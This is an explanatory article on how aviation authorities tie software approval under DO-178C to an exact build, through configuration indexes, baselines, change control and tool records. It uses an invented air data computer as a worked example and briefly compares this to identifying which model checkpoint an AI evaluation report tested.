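# How avionics certification is tied to an exact software build, and how AI evaluation reports identify the model tested

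## What aviation authorities approve when they approve software

Before an airliner may carry passengers, an aviation authority has to accept that its avionics (the aircraft's electronic systems) and their software meet the safety rules. The manufacturer supplies requirements, reviews, analyses and test results as evidence. The authority accepts that evidence for one precisely identified version of each program. If a developer later edits the code, or recompiles the same code with different settings, someone has to show that the old evidence still holds for the new version.

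Most of the industry follows the practice of two authorities, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They wrote their guidance on software to match, so it is nearly identical.

### Software has no certificate of its own

Neither authority certifies software as a standalone item. The American rules are in Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, which the US government keeps current online in the eCFR. Under Part 21, the FAA issues type certificates, which approve a design, for *products*, defined as aircraft, aircraft engines and propellers. The term *articles* covers materials, parts, components, processes and appliances.

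A flight computer is, in FAA terms, an article. The FAA can approve it along with the aircraft or separately, for example under a technical standard order (TSO), which sets a minimum standard for a common type of equipment. Either way, the FAA approves the software as part of the equipment that contains it.

Anyone may apply for a type certificate, but the applicant is usually an aircraft or engine manufacturer, which is responsible for its suppliers' software as well as its own. The applicant submits the type design (the definition of the product, to which every unit built must conform) with test reports and computations, shows how the product meets each applicable requirement, and certifies in a statement that it has done so. The FAA then examines the design and decides for itself whether the product meets the requirements. According to the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne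 Electronic Hardware*, the agency's Aircraft Certification Service deals with software for autopilots, flight controls and engine controls.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order for its certification staff and the designees who act for them, names sampling as the main way to assess a software project. A reviewer might pick one system requirement and trace it through the software requirements, design, source code and object code to the test cases and their results. This works only if all of those records concern the same program.

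Because software is approved as part of a product, its approval also does not transfer automatically to another aircraft. An applicant can use the original approval as the basis for a second installation, but must first review the software's service history and check that the earlier evidence met a high enough standard for the new use.

### DO-178C is one accepted means of compliance

Aircraft regulations set out what a system must achieve, but not how a developer should show that software achieves it. Most developers use DO-178C for this. RTCA, an American standards organisation, publishes it, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the equivalent text as ED-12C. The document sets out objectives for each part of the development process and describes the activities that can meet them and the evidence that they have been met. Non-members pay 250 euros for the EUROCAE version, *Software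 considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012).

The FAA recognises DO-178C, which is not law, through an advisory circular, AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular describes it as an acceptable means of showing compliance, but not the only one. An applicant who uses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

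The European counterpart is AMC 20-115D, EASA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). It adds that any other method must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the particular product or article. The industry has made little use of other methods. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, described compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, as the primary route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades.

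The FAA dates the first DO-178 to January 1982, though RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981. Revision A followed in 1985. Revision B, published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite that introduced the current five software levels. RTCA issued DO-178C in December 2011, and the authorities recognised it in 2013.

DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, is still the current edition in December 2026, and the FAA lists its circular AC 20-115D as active. The FAA (2025) described a successor, AC 20-115E, as a potential revision. A year later, the FAA (2026) listed it as the planned response to DO-395, a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software, but gave no completion date. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* lists the European version of that supplement as a draft with a target date of 30 June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, the page of the working group that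 maintains the standards jointly with RTCA, lists revisions of supporting documents due in 2029 and 2030 but no ED-12D.

Under AC 20-115D, a developer with established processes for the older DO-178B may still use them for new software. The conditions include a clean audit record and earlier use of the same processes on a certified product at an equal or higher software level. The developer may not claim that the resulting software satisfies DO-178C.

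### Software levels, life cycle data and certification credit

The amount of evidence the authority expects depends on the *software level*, a grade from A to E. Engineers first assess the whole system to determine what would happen to the aircraft if a given function failed. The severity of that effect sets the minimum level for the software that performs the function. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety.

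The level therefore applies to a particular use of the program as much as to the program itself. Suppose a supplier developed a display program to Level C, and an aircraft manufacturer now wants it for a function that requires Level A. Even if the code is excellent, the existing evidence is insufficient for Level A, and the supplier has to bring the development records up to that standard before the authority will accept them.

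*Life cycle data* is everything a project produces to plan, direct, explain, define or record its work, or to give evidence of it, from the first plans to the last test results. DO-178C describes 22 kinds. An applicant sends the authority a specified part of the data and must make the rest available on request.

The applicant gets *certification credit* for a piece of this work when the authority accepts that it satisfies a requirement. Under the definition that the FAA takes from DO-178, credit can go to a software process, a software product or a demonstration. Developers run thousands of tests for their own information, and even a sound test earns no credit unless the authority accepts it. The FAA gives credit for tests of the complete system, such as flight tests, only if it approved the test plan beforehand. For each such test, its staff should also establish that the test article, set-up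 and procedure were the ones intended and that the results are valid.

### The type design of a program

The definition of type design in 14 CFR 21.31 was written with physical parts in mind and does not mention software by name. It covers the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration; information on dimensions, materials and processes; and certain limitations on maintenance and use. It also includes any other data needed to judge, by comparison, the airworthiness of later products of the same type.

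The FAA order defines the type design for software as consisting of at least six items, taken from DO-178B. For newer projects, the equivalent section of DO-178C serves the same purpose.

| Item | What it is | Part of the type design at Level D? |
|---|---|---|
| Software Requirements Data | What the program must do | Yes |
| Design Description | How the program's parts are arranged to do it | No |
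| Source Code | The program as its programmers wrote it | No |
| Executable Object Code | The binary program that runs on the aircraft computer | Yes |
| Software Configuration Index | The document that lists exactly what makes up the software product | Yes |
| Software Accomplishment Summary | The developer's final account of how the project met its plans and objectives | Yes |

The exception for Level D, the lowest level with a safety effect, comes from AC 20-115D, and EASA makes the same one. It is a small concession to projects where little is at stake. The authority will accept a definition of a Level D program that leaves out the source code, but the definition must still include the binary.

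The binary should be listed separately from the source code at every level because a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a binary, can produce different programs from the same text depending on its options. For example, suppose a routine adds up eight whole-number sensor readings. With optimisation switched off, the compiler might produce a loop that runs eight times, each time fetching the running total from memory and checking whether it has finished. With optimisation for speed, the same compiler might write out eight additions in a row and keep the total in the processor. Both versions give the same sum, but the second will usually run faster and need less working memory, while its instructions may take up more storage.

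Suppose the aircraft computer allows the whole program 10 milliseconds per cycle, and the optimised version never needed more than 8 in testing. If an engineer then builds the delivery copy with optimisation off, that copy might need 12 milliseconds and miss its deadline, even though the source code is unchanged. The timing results would be correct for the tested binary but would not apply to the delivered one. Checking only the program's arithmetic would not reveal the difference.

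A *build* is the binary that one such run of the tools produces from particular source files with particular settings. Some evidence, such as a review of the requirements, can apply unchanged to a new build. Evidence about timing or memory use applies only to the build on which the developer obtained it, until someone shows that it also holds for another.

### What the applicant tests must match the design

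The legal root of this practice is older than airborne software and applies to wing spars as much as to programs. Under 14 CFR 21.33, in the text of August 2026 given in the eCFR's *Inspection and tests*, an applicant must carry out the inspections and tests needed to determine four things:

1. that the product meets the rules that apply to it;
2. that the product and its materials match their specifications in the type design;
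3. that each part matches its drawing;
4. that the manufacturer made and assembled everything in the way the type design lays down.

The applicant must show the last three before presenting an aircraft, or any part of one, to the FAA for test. The applicant may not then change the aircraft or part before the test, even to improve it. The FAA can authorise exceptions to both rules.

The British version of the European rule, the UK CAA's *Inspections and tests*, similarly requires the applicant to verify before each test that the test specimen adequately conforms to the *proposed* type design and that the measuring equipment is adequate and properly calibrated. "Proposed" is the more exact word because the authority usually has not approved the design by the time of a certification test.

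For software, the type design data take the place of drawings. The binary on the test aircraft must be the one identified in the configuration index, and the authority checks this through a conformity inspection. This match is required even though DO-178C is optional. The FAA tells its staff that the same ideas about conformity should still apply when an applicant uses another means of compliance.

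A flight test gives direct evidence about one aircraft with one set of software aboard, but the authority wants to draw a conclusion about every aircraft the manufacturer will build to the design. It can do so only if the test aircraft matched the design and the later aircraft match it too.

Developers of AI models make a similar inference. A model's *weights* are the numbers learned in training that, together with its architecture, define the model. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is a *checkpoint*. Developers and outside evaluators publish evaluation reports on what a model can do and how safely it behaves, which usually identify the model by a version name. A reader who wants to rely on the results needs to know which checkpoint the evaluators tested and whether it is the one people are using.

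## How the configuration index identifies a build

A build needs a unique identifier before anyone can attach evidence to it. DO-178C treats assigning identifiers as a separate task, called *configuration identification*. The developer records the identifiers in the configuration index.

### Identifiers come before use

A *configuration item* is anything a project identifies and controls as a unit, such as a source file, a test procedure or a binary. Under section 7.2.1 of DO-178C, the developer gives an identifier to every configuration item, every separately controlled part of an item, and every combination of items that makes up a software product. The combinations need identifiers because the same item can be part of more than one product. For example, if a program works with either of two data files, there are two products, and someone who specifies only the program when ordering could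 receive either one.

An item must have its identifier before another process uses it, another document refers to it, or anyone manufactures or loads software from it. Suppose a tester runs an unlabelled draft on Monday, a programmer edits the file on Tuesday, and someone labels it version 1 on Wednesday. The test record can refer only to "the draft", so nobody can show later whether the tester ran version 1.

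These rules apply at every software level with a safety effect. Pothon (2012) notes in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that all the configuration management objectives still apply at Level D, where the type design need not include the source code. The developer must still keep the source code because the program would be hard to regenerate without it.

A hardware unit usually carries its part number on a plate, but the plate can't identify *field-loadable software*, which is software that a mechanic can replace while the unit stays in the aircraft. When physical inspection cannot establish which software is present, DO-178C recommends that the binary and any separate data file contain an identifier that other parts of the system or equipment can read. A mechanic could then read the part number on a maintenance display. The FAA circular on DO-178C also says that someone should be able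 to verify the part number of field-loadable software after loading it.

ARINC, which publishes avionics standards, describes the same arrangement in its *Guidance for the Management of Field Loadable Software*. Under that guidance, the software has its own part number, which staff can verify electronically on the aircraft. Changing the software doesn't change the hardware's part number, so the plate on the box looks the same before and after an update.

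### The entries in the index

Section 11.16 of DO-178C lists eleven entries for the configuration index. Some apply only if the product has the feature in question.

| Entry | What it records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | The product's identifier and version | Nobody can tie the list of files to the product that the authority approved |
| Executable object code and parameter data item files | The files that go into the aircraft computer | An inspector has nothing to compare with the software in the computer |
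| Source code components | Each source file and its version | A developer rebuilds the program from the wrong revision of a file |
| Previously developed software | Components from earlier projects or outside suppliers, such as an operating system | A supplier reports a defect, and the developer cannot tell which products contain the faulty version |
| Life cycle data | Plans, requirements, tests and results, with their versions | A reader cannot tell which requirements the tests covered |
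| Archive and release media | Where the master copies are, and the medium that carries the released software | The identifier is correct, but nobody can find the file |
| Build instructions | The steps and data for compiling and linking, and the procedure for recovering the software | The right source code yields a different binary |
| Environment index | A reference to the separate list of tools and computers, if there is one | A developer follows the right instructions with the wrong compiler version |
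| Integrity checks | Values computed from the binary, if the developer uses them | A wrong or damaged file passes inspection because its label is right |
| User-modifiable software | Procedures, methods and tools for changes that an airline may make within agreed limits | An airline makes a change that the approval does not cover |
| Loading | How to load the software into the hardware | A mechanic loads the right file in the wrong way |

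The entry for source code needs version numbers as well as file names, because a reviewer's approval of the thirteenth revision of a file called airspeed.c is no evidence about the fourteenth. DO-178B already called for names and versions, but Pothon notes that DO-178C explicitly applies this to each source component.

DO-178C also removed compiler instructions from the definition of source code, where DO-178B had included them, so they now clearly belong with the build instructions. An index that listed every source file correctly but omitted the optimisation setting would match both the optimised and unoptimised builds.

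Document versions matter too. Suppose issue 5 of the requirements allows a computer 100 milliseconds to update the altitude, and issue 6 allows only 50. A test report that records a pass at 80 milliseconds is correct under issue 5 and wrong under issue 6. The index identifies which issue applies to the product. The test report has to identify the software version tested, so that a reader can match it with the index.

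The index can span several documents. For example, a developer can refer to a supplier's index for the operating system instead of listing all its files. The reference must include the version of the supplier's index. Otherwise, the supplier could issue a new version, and the same reference would lead to a different set of files.

The Software Accomplishment Summary is at the top of this structure. It identifies the software by part number and version, and cites the configuration index and the environment index by identifier and version. An authority that accepts the summary can follow these references down to individual file revisions.

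### Parameter data item files

Many airborne programs read settings or tables from a separate file. Such a file is a *parameter data item file* if its data can change the program's behavior without changing the program itself, and if the project controls the file separately. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for certification engineers who know the older edition, lists the sections on these files as entirely new in DO-178C. Developers who still use their DO-178B processes may keep an existing method for such data only if the FAA accepted it on an earlier project. Otherwise, they should set up a new one under DO-178C.

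An air data computer shows why the file needs its own identity. The computer works out altitude from the outside air pressure, which it measures through small openings in the aircraft's skin. Air flowing past the fuselage makes the reading slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on the aircraft's speed and shape. At 35,000 feet in a standard atmosphere, a pressure error of 1 per cent shifts the computed altitude by about 210 feet. A manufacturer could sell one program for several aircraft types and put each type's corrections in a separate data file. If a mechanic loads the file for another aircraft type, the altitude will be wrong even if every bit of the program is as approved.

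DO-178C has two objectives for verifying these files, and *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022) explains how they differ. The paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE whose papers are informational and not official policy.

- *The file is correct and complete.* The file must have the structure that the software's high-level requirements define, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Each element must have the correct value, be consistent with the other elements and comply with its defined attributes, such as a permitted range. This applies at Levels A to D.
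- *Verification has covered every element.* This applies at Levels A to C, with independent verification at Levels A and B. The developer could meet it by tracing each element to a test case, a procedure and a result. The Forum compares it to measuring how much of a program's code the tests have exercised, and gives as the reason that a data file may be large and complex.

A range check in the program is not enough to meet the first objective. Corrections of 1 and 2 per cent may both be within the permitted range, but at most one is right for a given aircraft at a given speed.

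According to the FAA, the developer can verify the data separately from the program only if the project meets every condition DO-178C sets for doing so, which depends on how the program handles the data. Otherwise, the developer has to verify the two together, and the results apply to that combination of program and data.

#### When the authority approves program and data as a pair

Some data files are complete before certification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives the example of files that define which data the aircraft's components send and receive over a shared data bus. The developer verifies the contents along with the rest of the software, and the approval covers the program with those values. Changing the values requires a change impact analysis, new verification and a new certification, even if the program stays the same.

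Other files cannot exist at that stage. One of the Forum's examples is an engine control computer with Level A software and a pressure sensor whose errors could cause the engine to flame out. The manufacturer calibrates each sensor during production and loads a table of corrections for it. There could be hundreds or thousands of different tables, so the software requirements fix the size of the table and the range of its values. The developer verifies the program against those limits with one or more sample files.

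The configuration index and the accomplishment summary do not list the individual tables. The manufacturer treats their contents as manufacturing data and checks them in each unit's acceptance test. Two engine computers can therefore match every entry in the same index and still hold different data, and an investigator would have to check a computer's production records to find out what it contains. Missing engine calibration data contributed to the 2015 crash of an Airbus A400M transport aircraft.

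If wrong data could affect safety and the values are filled in after certification, the Forum recommends that the certification plan and the accomplishment summary identify what the software process controls and what the manufacturing process controls. The manufacturer then needs its own approved process for filling in and verifying the files. One aircraft manufacturer keeps a record for each file with its specification, identification and test results, and a matrix of the hardware and software it is compatible with.

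An airline may also fill in some of these files, though the engine calibration table would not qualify. The developer can class the data as user-modifiable only after establishing that it does not adversely affect safety, operational capabilities, the crew's workload, the fixed parts of the software or the mechanisms that protect them.

### A worked index

The index of a real product can run to many pages, most of them lists of source files. India's military airworthiness authority, CEMILAC, issued a template for such an index in February 2025, *Software Configuration Index* (2025). The cover has spaces for the system's part number and its level from A to E. A table gives each software component's name, version and checksum (a simple integrity check). Later sections cover the tools, source files, reused software, life cycle data, build steps and archive. CEMILAC offers the template as guidance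 and lets developers remove what does not apply.

The index below, for an invented air data computer called the ADC-200, follows that model. It is shorter than a real index, and all its numbers are made up.

**Software Configuration Index, document ADC200-SCI, issue 3**
**Equipment:** ADC-200 air data computer, hardware part number 7310-0100-02
**Software level:** A

| Entry | Item | Part number or document | Version |
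|---|---|---|---|
| Software product | Air data software for aircraft type X | 7310-0400-03 | 3 |
| Executable object code | adc_main.bin, 412,880 bytes | 7310-0410-05 | 5 |
| Parameter data item file | pressure_x.dat, 4,096 bytes | 7310-0420-02 | 2 |
| Source code | airspeed.c | – | 14 |
| | altitude.c | – | 9 |
| | sensor_io.c | – | 22 |
| Previously developed software | Real-time operating system | RK-OS | 4.2 |
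| Life cycle data | Software Requirements Data | ADC200-SRD | Issue 6 |
| | Design Description | ADC200-SDD | Issue 5 |
| | Software Verification Results | ADC200-SVR | Issue 3 |
| | Software Accomplishment Summary | ADC200-SAS | Issue 3 |
| Archive | Master copies at two sites | Archive record AR-0117 | – |
| Release medium | Encrypted memory card | 7310-0490-03 | 3 |
| Build instructions | Compiler and linker steps and options | ADC200-BLD | Issue 4 |
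| Environment index | Tools and computers | ADC200-ECI | Issue 2 |
| Integrity check, program | 32-bit cyclic redundancy check | 9A3F61C8 | – |
| Integrity check, data file | 32-bit cyclic redundancy check | 1D70B45E | – |
| User-modifiable software | None | – | – |
| Loading procedure | Loading through the maintenance port | ADC200-LDP | Issue 2 |

The example follows the template except that CEMILAC's source listing has no column for each file's version, only for its name, size and last compilation date. Size and date are poor substitutes, because changing a constant from 0.97 to 0.79 leaves a file's size the same, and recompiling an unchanged file gives it a new date.

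Suppose a programmer corrects an error in airspeed.c. The file becomes version 15, and the rebuilt program gets the part number 7310-0410-06 and, almost certainly, a different check value. The combination of program and data becomes 7310-0400-04, and the developer issues a new index. The data file keeps its part number and check value, and the plate on the computer still shows 7310-0100-02.

If the developer adapts the product to aircraft type Y instead, the program can stay at 7310-0410-05 with the same check value. The new correction file and the new combination each get their own part number. Someone looking only at the program's part number could not tell which aircraft the computer was set up for.

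### Names, part numbers and check values

"ADC-200" is a marketing name that stays the same through many versions of the software. A more specific name, such as "ADC-200 Standard 3", might refer to a set of functions, but the developer could still correct errors and issue several builds under it. Neither name is precise enough for ordering a replacement or identifying what someone tested.

A part number such as 7310-0410-05 refers to one approved item. The developer assigns the number, the index records it, and mechanics use it to order, install and track the software. ARINC's *Loadable Software Standards* (2019) sets common rules for numbering, labelling and formatting loadable software, so that parts from different suppliers work with the same loading systems. Its part numbers include a three-character code for the manufacturer and two check characters.

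Those check characters help catch mistakes in copying the part number. They are calculated from its other characters, so they do not depend on the file's contents. The table of contents of ARINC's *Loadable Software Part Definition Format* lists separate appendices for the check characters and for the cyclic redundancy checks that protect the data.

A check value such as 9A3F61C8 is calculated from the contents of the file. Suppose the developer of the ADC-200 makes a late correction, rebuilds the program and forgets to change the part number inside it. The maintenance display will now show 7310-0410-05 for two different binaries. A technician who computes the check value of each file will almost certainly get two different results, and can compare them with the index to see which binary is approved. The check value alone doesn't show that a file is approved, because anyone can compute one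 for any file.

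## How baselines and change control keep evidence attached to a build

A configuration index is useful only while the items it lists stay unchanged. If an engineer could edit issue 6 of the requirements without changing the issue number, existing test reports that cite issue 6 would refer to text the tester never saw. DO-178C guards against this by requiring baselines and a procedure for changing them.

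### Setting up a baseline

A *baseline* is a fixed, approved set of configuration items against which a project measures later changes. NASA's guidebook on configuration management describes it as the software and documentation at a given point in the life cycle. A project can have several baselines, such as one each for the approved requirements, the finished design and the product.

Under section 7.2.2 of DO-178C, the developer sets up baselines for the items used to gain certification credit. The developer may also set up intermediate baselines to help keep the work in order. The finished product needs its own baseline, which the configuration index defines. In the sample index, issue 3 defines the product baseline for the ADC-200, an invented air data computer.

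The developer keeps each baseline in a controlled library and protects it from change. A programmer who wants to change a file works on a copy. If the project approves the change, it goes into a *derived baseline*, which consists of the old baseline plus the approved changes. The old baseline stays in the library unchanged, so anyone can still look up what an earlier test report refers to.

### The two rules that preserve the evidence

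Section 7.2.4 of DO-178C requires a new identifier for a configuration item after any change, however small. If a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in version 9 of a source file, the file becomes version 10, even though the binary will probably not change because compilers ignore comments. If harmless changes were exempt, someone would have to decide which changes were harmless before recording them, and if they were wrong, there would be no record of the change. Under DO-178C, the developer records the change first and works out its effects afterwards.

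The other rule is that a new baseline must be traceable to the baseline it came from if the developer wants credit for work done on the old one. The same applies to individual items. A developer who repeated all the work on the new baseline would not need this traceability, but that would be very expensive for a large program.

Suppose version 22 of a source file is in both the old and the new baseline. A reviewer approved that version last year, and the approval still holds because the file has not changed. Now suppose a supplier delivers an improved program with no record of which version it started from. Until someone has compared all the files and documents, nobody can tell which of the old reviews apply to the new program.

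### From a problem report to a new baseline

Suppose the ADC-200 must show a change in airspeed within 250 milliseconds. It takes a pressure reading every 50 milliseconds and averages the last eight, so a sudden change can take up to 400 milliseconds to show in full. The original tests missed this because they changed the pressure slowly. After release, a tester connecting the computer to a new display notices the delay.

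The tester writes a *problem report* that describes the behaviour and identifies the affected item, program 7310-0410-05. The report will later include the corrective action. Under DO-178C, teams also write problem reports when a document is faulty or when they did not follow their own plans.

In a *change review*, reviewers then decide whether to accept or reject the proposed correction. They assess how the problem and the correction affect the system requirements, and inform the engineers responsible for the system's safety assessment. For instance, averaging fewer readings would make the airspeed respond faster but let through more noise from the sensor, which might matter to another system that uses the signal. The reviewers also identify the documents and files that need to change and confirm that each has an identifier.

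Here the reviewers approve it, and the developer traces the error to the design. The requirement of 250 milliseconds was right, and the source code averaged eight readings, as the Design Description specified. Work starts again at the design because DO-178C requires the developer to repeat the software processes from the point where the change affects their outputs.

A designer changes the number of readings from eight to four, which brings the longest delay down to 200 milliseconds, and a colleague reviews the new design. A programmer changes airspeed.c to match, and someone reviews the code. The team rebuilds the program and adds a test with a sudden change in pressure. It uses a change impact analysis to determine which older tests it must run again. The requirements have not changed, so nobody needs to review them again.

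Changing the number in the source code and leaving the design alone would have been quicker, and the program would have worked. But the Design Description would still have called for eight readings, and a programmer who later compared the two might have changed the code back to eight to match.

The main entries in the two baselines would look like this:

| Item | Old baseline | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
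| Software product | 7310-0400-03 | 7310-0400-04 |
| Program | 7310-0410-05 | 7310-0410-06 |
| Data file | 7310-0420-02 | 7310-0420-02 |
| Software Requirements Data | Issue 6 | Issue 6 |
| Design Description | Issue 5 | Issue 6 |
| airspeed.c | Version 14 | Version 15 |
| altitude.c | Version 9 | Version 9 |
| sensor_io.c | Version 22 | Version 22 |
| Software Verification Results | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
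| Software Configuration Index | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |

The developer must also be able to report the identifiers of items and baselines, the status of problem reports, the history of changes and what it has released. DO-178C calls this *configuration status accounting*. An airline can then use the part number to find out whether its computers have the slow airspeed display.

These duties continue after approval for as long as the equipment is in service, and they also apply to suppliers who do part of the work.

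### Two control categories

A project produces too many records to put them all through a change review, so DO-178C defines two control categories, CC1 and CC2. Its Table 7-1 lists the minimum activities for each.

| Activity | CC1 | CC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the item an identifier | Yes | Yes |
| Trace it to the item it came from | Yes | Yes |
| Give it a new identifier whenever it changes | Yes | Yes |
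| Protect it from unauthorised changes | Yes | Yes |
| Make sure that people can retrieve it | Yes | Yes |
| Retain it to meet airworthiness requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Put it in a protected baseline | Yes | No |
| Handle its faults through problem reports | Yes | No |
| Record, approve and track changes to it | Yes | No |
| Hold change reviews | Yes | No |
| Report on its status and history | Yes | No |
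| Look after storage media and keep duplicates in separate archives | Yes | No |
| Release it formally before manufacture | Yes | No |

At every level from A to D, the requirements, the binary and the configuration index are CC1, while test results and problem reports are CC2. A test result records what happened on one occasion, so a tester who repeats the test writes a new record rather than revising the old one. Compilers and other tools that build or load the software need at least CC2.

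Some items change category with the software level. Test procedures, for example, are CC1 at Levels A and B but CC2 at Levels C and D. On a Level A project, an engineer must have changes to a test procedure reviewed and approved. On a Level D project, DO-178C doesn't require that review, but the revised procedure still needs a new version number.

The categories differ, but the objectives of configuration management apply at every level from A to D, because a test of an unidentified build is useless at any of them.

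### Software that airlines may change

The product baseline does not cover *user-modifiable software*, which an airline may change without review by the authority, the aircraft manufacturer or the equipment supplier. For example, a monitoring computer might let an airline choose which engine readings to store for its maintenance staff. The airline could then change the selection every week without changing the identifier of the product baseline.

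The baseline includes the components that mark the boundary of the modifiable part and protect the rest of the software from it. Because the authority has no evidence about an airline's future selections, it relies on evidence that no selection can interfere with the approved software. That evidence depends on the protection staying exactly as approved.

The FAA's previous order on software approval, replaced in 2018, was more detailed than the agency's current guidance. If software provided the protection, the developer had to build it to the highest software level of the system. The protection had to survive any change or failure in the modifiable part, and it could not depend on anything the airline did. The airline took over responsibility for configuration management, quality assurance and verification of the part it modified. If the airline altered the protection or the fixed software,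 it violated the type design, and the FAA could rescind the aircraft's type certificate.

The configuration index does not show what an airline has changed. The old order advised considering a log of these changes, where appropriate, so that the authorities could review them.

### The software conformity review

Before the developer submits the final build for approval, its quality assurance staff carry out a *software conformity review*, which is separate from the authority's conformity inspection. In this review, described in section 8.3 of DO-178C, they check that the work and its records are complete and that the developer controls the binary and can regenerate it.

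The reviewers check, among other things, that:

- the team has completed the planned activities and kept records of them;
- the life cycle data follow the project's plans and trace back to the requirements;
- someone has evaluated every problem report and recorded its status;
- the software loads successfully when someone follows the released instructions;
- the current baseline is traceable to the previous one and its approved changes, if the developer claims credit for earlier software.

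In the ADC-200 example, the reviewers might find that the new index lists issue 6 of the Design Description while the latest design review covered issue 5. Even if the program worked correctly, there would be no evidence that anyone had reviewed the change from eight readings to four. Under the FAA's older order, the developer had to correct such deficiencies before the agency's final software review.

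Quality assurance staff also re-examine any problem reports that were deferred at an earlier conformity review. Deferral is possible because a build can be approved with known faults.

### Approved builds with known faults

An *open problem report* is one that the developer has not closed by the time of approval. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), also known as AC 20-189, and EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) give guidance on these reports for systems whose failure could have a major, hazardous or catastrophic effect. Like DO-178C, this guidance is an accepted method and not a legal requirement.

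A problem report stays open until the developer has corrected or fully mitigated the problem, verified the result and then confirmed it in a formal review.

The developer puts each open report in one of at least four classes. The examples here are invented.

| Class | What it covers | Example in an air data computer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A possible major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or a possible breach of the operating rules | The altitude output can freeze after a brief loss of power |
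| Functional | Any other actual or possible effect on a function | The maintenance display shows the wrong time for a sensor fault |
| Process | A failure to follow the process that cannot affect safety or function | The team did not file the attendance list for a review |
| Life cycle data | A fault in a record that does not come from a process failure | The Design Description has a misspelt heading |

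If a report fits more than one class, it goes in the highest. This prevents a developer from treating missing evidence as a paperwork problem. EASA gives the example of a requirement that the team did not fully verify because of a fault in its process. The report has to be classed as functional or significant, rather than process, because nobody knows yet whether the software meets the requirement.

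The right class can also depend on the aircraft. An engine manufacturer may regard a loss of thrust as minor for the engine, but its effect on the aircraft could be more severe. The report is significant unless the manufacturer can confirm that the effect on the aircraft would also be no more than minor. In general, suppliers should choose the significant class when the right class depends on the installation.

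The developer should resolve a significant problem before approval unless it is mitigated or justified well enough to make its effect on safety acceptable. If the altitude output can freeze, for example, the applicant might argue that the aircraft detects the frozen value and switches to a second computer. The authority's decision depends on how good the detection is and whether the same fault could affect both computers at once.

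The developer summarizes all the remaining open reports and gives the summary to the companies affected and, on request, to the authority. The software's accomplishment summary can serve as this summary. For each report, it identifies the affected item by part number or name and describes the problem, the conditions in which it occurs and any known relationship to other open reports. These relationships matter because one fault can make another worse. For example, a wrong reading may be tolerable while a warning accompanies it, but not if another fault suppresses the warning. For significant and functional problems, the summary also covers mitigations and any limits on how crews may use the equipment. For the lower classes, it must justify the conclusion that the error cannot affect safety or function.

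Leaving a minor fault in place can be sensible, because fixing it would produce a new binary and reopen the question of which test results still apply. But in its older order, the FAA treated many open problem reports as a sign that the software might not be mature. It told applicants to set a target limit on how many they would defer and a deadline for resolving them.

The faults still matter when another manufacturer wants to use the same build. In its circular on DO-178C, the FAA tells applicants who reuse older software to check the software's open problem reports for possible safety effects in the new installation, and to plan how to resolve them. A slow airspeed reading might be harmless on a cockpit display but unacceptable in an autopilot that uses the same signal.

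## Recording the tools so that the build can be reproduced

To correct a fault in a released program, a developer needs both the source code and the tools used to build it, because a different compiler could produce a different binary from the same source. DO-178C therefore requires a record of these tools, called the Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index, or *environment index* for short.

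### What the environment index lists

Section 11.15 of DO-178C calls for four groups of entries:

- the computers on which the developer works, and their operating systems;
- the tools that produce the software, such as compilers, linkers (which join the compiled pieces into one program and give each a place in memory), loaders, tools that compute check values, and code generators with their options;
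- the test environment, including test and analysis tools;
- any qualified tools, with the data that support their qualification.

The compiler and linker options go in the build instructions instead. A developer may put the whole environment index inside the configuration index.

According to the FAA, the purpose of the environment index is to help people reproduce the environment. They might need to do so to rebuild the program, test it again or modify it. For the ADC-200, the invented air data computer, part of the index might look like this:

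**Environment index, document ADC200-ECI, issue 2**

| Use | Item | Version | Check value of the tool's binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build computer | W-310 workstation | Revision B | – |
| Operating system | DeskOS | 10.4 | – |
| Compiler | kcc | 7.2.1 | 5E0C91A7 |
| Linker | klink | 7.2.0 | B31F66D2 |
| Loader | portload | 3.0 | 08D4A9F3 |
| Coverage tool (qualified) | covmeter | 5.1 | C7729E10 |
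| Test rig | ADC-200 bench | Revision C | – |

The last column is there because section 7.5 of DO-178C tells the developer to identify the binary of each tool used to develop, control, build, verify or load the software. A version number is not enough, because the supplier of kcc could correct a fault in version 7.2.1 and replace the file on its website without changing the number. Two engineers who installed version 7.2.1 a month apart might then get different programs from the same source code.

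F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, builds each app in whatever environment is current at the time and keeps no explicit record of which one it used. When Nanni, Malka and colleagues rebuilt old versions for *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), they therefore had to guess the environment from each app's publication date. The guess sometimes failed for apps published around a change of operating system. When they picked the environment by hand for 34 failed builds, 20 succeeded.

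### Regenerating a released binary

DO-178C distinguishes between copying a binary, which is enough for manufacturing more units, and regenerating it from source, which a developer may have to do for an investigation or a modification. Suppose that ten years after release an investigator wants to know how program 7310-0410-05 handles a blocked pressure sensor. The source code is much easier to read than the binary, but the investigator first has to know that it is the right source code. An engineer can find out as follows:

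1. *Retrieve the source.* The engineer takes issue 3 of the configuration index and fetches each file from the archive in the version listed, such as version 14 of airspeed.c, along with version 4.2 of the operating system that the program includes.
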